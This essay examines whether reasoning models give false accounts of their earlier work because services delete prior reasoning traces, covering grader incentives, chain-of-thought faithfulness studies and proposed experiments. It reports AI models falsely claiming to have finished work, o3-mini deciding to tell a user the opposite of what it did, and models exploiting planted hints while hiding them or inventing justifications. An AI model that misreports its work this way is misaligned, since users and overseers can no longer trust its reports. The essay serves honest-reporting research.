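The software that assembles the conversation deletes the earlier reasoning, without changing the model's parameters. This deletion could lead a model to invent explanations even if training had never rewarded them. It has an effect through training only if graders rewarded plausible explanations that the model gave after its earlier reasoning had been deleted. That can't happen when training uses single questions, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the model is never asked a follow-up question. OpenAI has not published whether o3's training included conversations in which earlier reasoning was deleted before a follow-up question.

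If a model was trained on questions about its deleted reasoning, even a careful grader could have taught it to guess. Suppose the grader has the original trace and gives 1 for an account that matches it, 0 for one that doesn't, and $t$ for admitting that the reasoning is gone. The model can't see the trace, so it can only describe the method it probably used. Guessing earns more on average whenever its chance of being right, $p$, is above $t$, as it does when abstaining on a factual question earns partial credit. With $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, training favours guessing, although one in five guesses is false. A grader that judged only plausibility would do more harm, because it would reward an account of the usual method whether or not the model had used it.

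If the trace stays in the conversation, the result changes even though the reward is the same. The model could copy its account from the trace, so $p$ would be close to 1, and a grader that checks against the trace would favour accurate accounts. A developer who finds invented explanations after training with deletion would therefore need to vary the deletion and the reward separately to measure how much each contributes.

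### Why deletion is not enough

A model that has lost its earlier reasoning doesn't have to invent an explanation, because it can truthfully say that it no longer has that reasoning. But to say this, it has to know that the reasoning existed and that the service removed it. Nothing in the conversation shows this, so the model would have to learn it from training or from the developer's instructions. A model that always gave this answer would be wrong on a service that keeps the reasoning.

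Transluce found that OpenAI's GPT-series models made false claims about their actions less often than the o-series models did. The GPT-series models have no record of hidden reasoning either, because they never write any, so the lack of a record can't by itself explain the difference. It might still explain part of it, because an ordinary chat model often writes its working in the visible answer, which remains available in the next turn. A reasoning model may put the same working in its hidden trace and show the user only a short answer, so deleting the trace can leave it with less of its earlier working to refer to.

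Models also make false claims about their work before any reasoning is deleted. In one of Halstead and Westover's examples, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning shows the model recognising, within a single turn, that it had skipped steps and then deciding to tell the user the opposite.

Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 fits the missing-information argument better. Those models usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked them directly, and by default both keep reasoning from earlier turns. But this doesn't show that keeping the reasoning caused the admissions. The models could also have seen from their files and tool calls that the work was incomplete, and they differ from o3 in many other ways.

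### Would the trace give a true account?

Keeping the trace helps only if it records how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the trace mentioned using the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

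A model that reread one of the other traces would find an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint. It could report the trace accurately and still give the user a false explanation.

The same paper gives direct evidence about outcome reward. Outcome-based training on mathematics and programming at first made the model's traces more likely to reveal the hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 20% on the harder science test GPQA. The team also trained models in six environments that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of traces. In some traces they made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

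These results show that outcome reward can teach a model to use a shortcut without teaching it to disclose it. They don't show that the reward favoured concealment. A trace that mentioned using the hint would have received the same reward as one that didn't, so training may simply not have pushed the models to start mentioning it. The hints also made the reasoning unnecessary, since a model can just copy the suggested option. On a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results to get the answer, so its trace is likely to be a better record of how it got there.

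The research note *Inference time compute more faithful* reports early results in which reasoning models showed a large improvement in faithfulness, meaning they more reliably described the factors behind their decisions. Even a large improvement can still leave many traces incomplete, so these results are compatible with the less encouraging evidence.

Models can misdescribe how they did even a simple calculation that involved no written reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some internal features approximated the sum while others worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the team asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

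No reasoning had been deleted in that case. The model had never written down its method and apparently could not recover it from its own activations. The team suggests that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. Pretraining alone could therefore produce a confident false account of a calculation, which weakens the case that either the reward or the missing trace is the cause.

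The paper also has an example in which the written working is itself invented. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply a cosine by 5 and round down, but it could not compute the cosine. The user suggested that the answer was 4, so the model worked backwards from 4 to a suitable value for the cosine, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. If the model had later reread this working, it would have found what looked like a sound calculation, although it had never done that calculation.

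The effect of deleting earlier reasoning therefore depends on the user's question. To answer "Did you run any code?", a model needs only a record of its actions, and a log of tool calls is better evidence than a reasoning trace. To answer "Which numbers did you try?", it needs the trace, which is a good record if the model tried the numbers there. Answering "Why did you choose this option?" requires knowing what caused the choice inside the model, and the trace may omit those causes.

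### Which services now keep earlier reasoning

When Transluce tested o3 in April 2025, deleting earlier reasoning was normal. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the service discarded the reasoning of models like o3 and o4-mini after each turn but passed the questions and answers on to the next. Anthropic had a similar rule, and in August 2025 it still told developers in *Extended thinking* that they could leave out reasoning from previous turns unless they were using tools.

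Both companies have since changed the default for newer models. Anthropic did so starting with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced its version, "persisted reasoning", with GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The table shows the defaults listed in their guides as of November 2026.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 | Deleted |
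| GPT-5.6 models | Kept |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Deleted |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |

OpenAI also lists GPT-6.1 Sol as able to keep earlier reasoning but does not state the default for GPT-6 models. All these rules apply to the developer APIs. The ChatGPT and Claude apps may work differently.

Even under the older rule, a model could keep its reasoning while it worked through a series of tool calls. In its June 2026 guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI advised developers to send back all the reasoning since the user's last message so that the model could continue where it had stopped. An agent that reports on a job after a single instruction should therefore still have its reasoning, if the scaffold returns it. Deletion between turns is a poor explanation for false reports of finished work in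 that setting.

Reasoning that is kept by default may still not reach the model. With GPT-5.6, the software has to resend the full record of earlier responses or refer to a stored copy. OpenAI warns developers who manage conversations themselves to preserve every item in the output, because a program that resends only the visible messages loses the reasoning.

Earlier reasoning can also be lost in long conversations, because keeping it takes up space in the context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* recommends that developers who shorten a long conversation themselves replace it with a summary and start again without the earlier reasoning. The model then has only the summary as a record of what it did, so if the summary repeats a false claim, the evidence against that claim may be gone.

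Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so the service drops that reasoning when the software moves a conversation from Fable to Opus. A user who then asks "How did you work that out?" about one of Fable's answers is asking Opus to explain an answer it didn't produce, so any first-person account would be a fabrication.

### A test that nobody appears to have published

According to the missing-information argument, models invent explanations because they can't see their earlier reasoning. If that is right, they should invent fewer when they can see it. No published study appears to have compared the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning, although OpenAI's setting for GPT-5.6 now makes this easy. A researcher could record the first question and answer once, then ask the same follow-up many times with the setting on and off. The parameters and visible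 messages would be identical, so any difference beyond chance would come from the model's access to its earlier reasoning.

A third version of the conversation should omit the reasoning but include a notice that the service removed it. If the notice reduces invention as much as restoring the reasoning does, the model invents explanations mainly because nothing in the conversation indicates that reasoning is missing. If the notice has little effect but restoring the reasoning has a large one, the model tends to supply an account whether or not it has the information. If false accounts are equally common in all three versions, deletion is not the main cause, and the reward may be.

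The judges would need to know what the model did. OpenAI and Anthropic show users only summaries of the reasoning, so an outside researcher could check claims about tool calls but not most claims about calculations. With an open model that shows its full trace, the researcher could check both. Some follow-up questions should be neutral, such as "Did you use a program?", and others should assume that a program ran. The judges should count true accounts, false accounts, admissions of not knowing and refusals separately. Several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning, and a refusal is neither honest disclosure nor invention.

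Testing a finished model with its earlier reasoning deleted would show the effect of deletion, but not whether training had made the model more likely to invent explanations. To find that out, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning removed, rewarding one copy for any plausible account and the other only for admitting that the reasoning was gone. If the first copy invented more explanations than the starting model did, and kept doing so when its earlier reasoning was restored, the reward would have taught it to invent explanations even when no information was missing.
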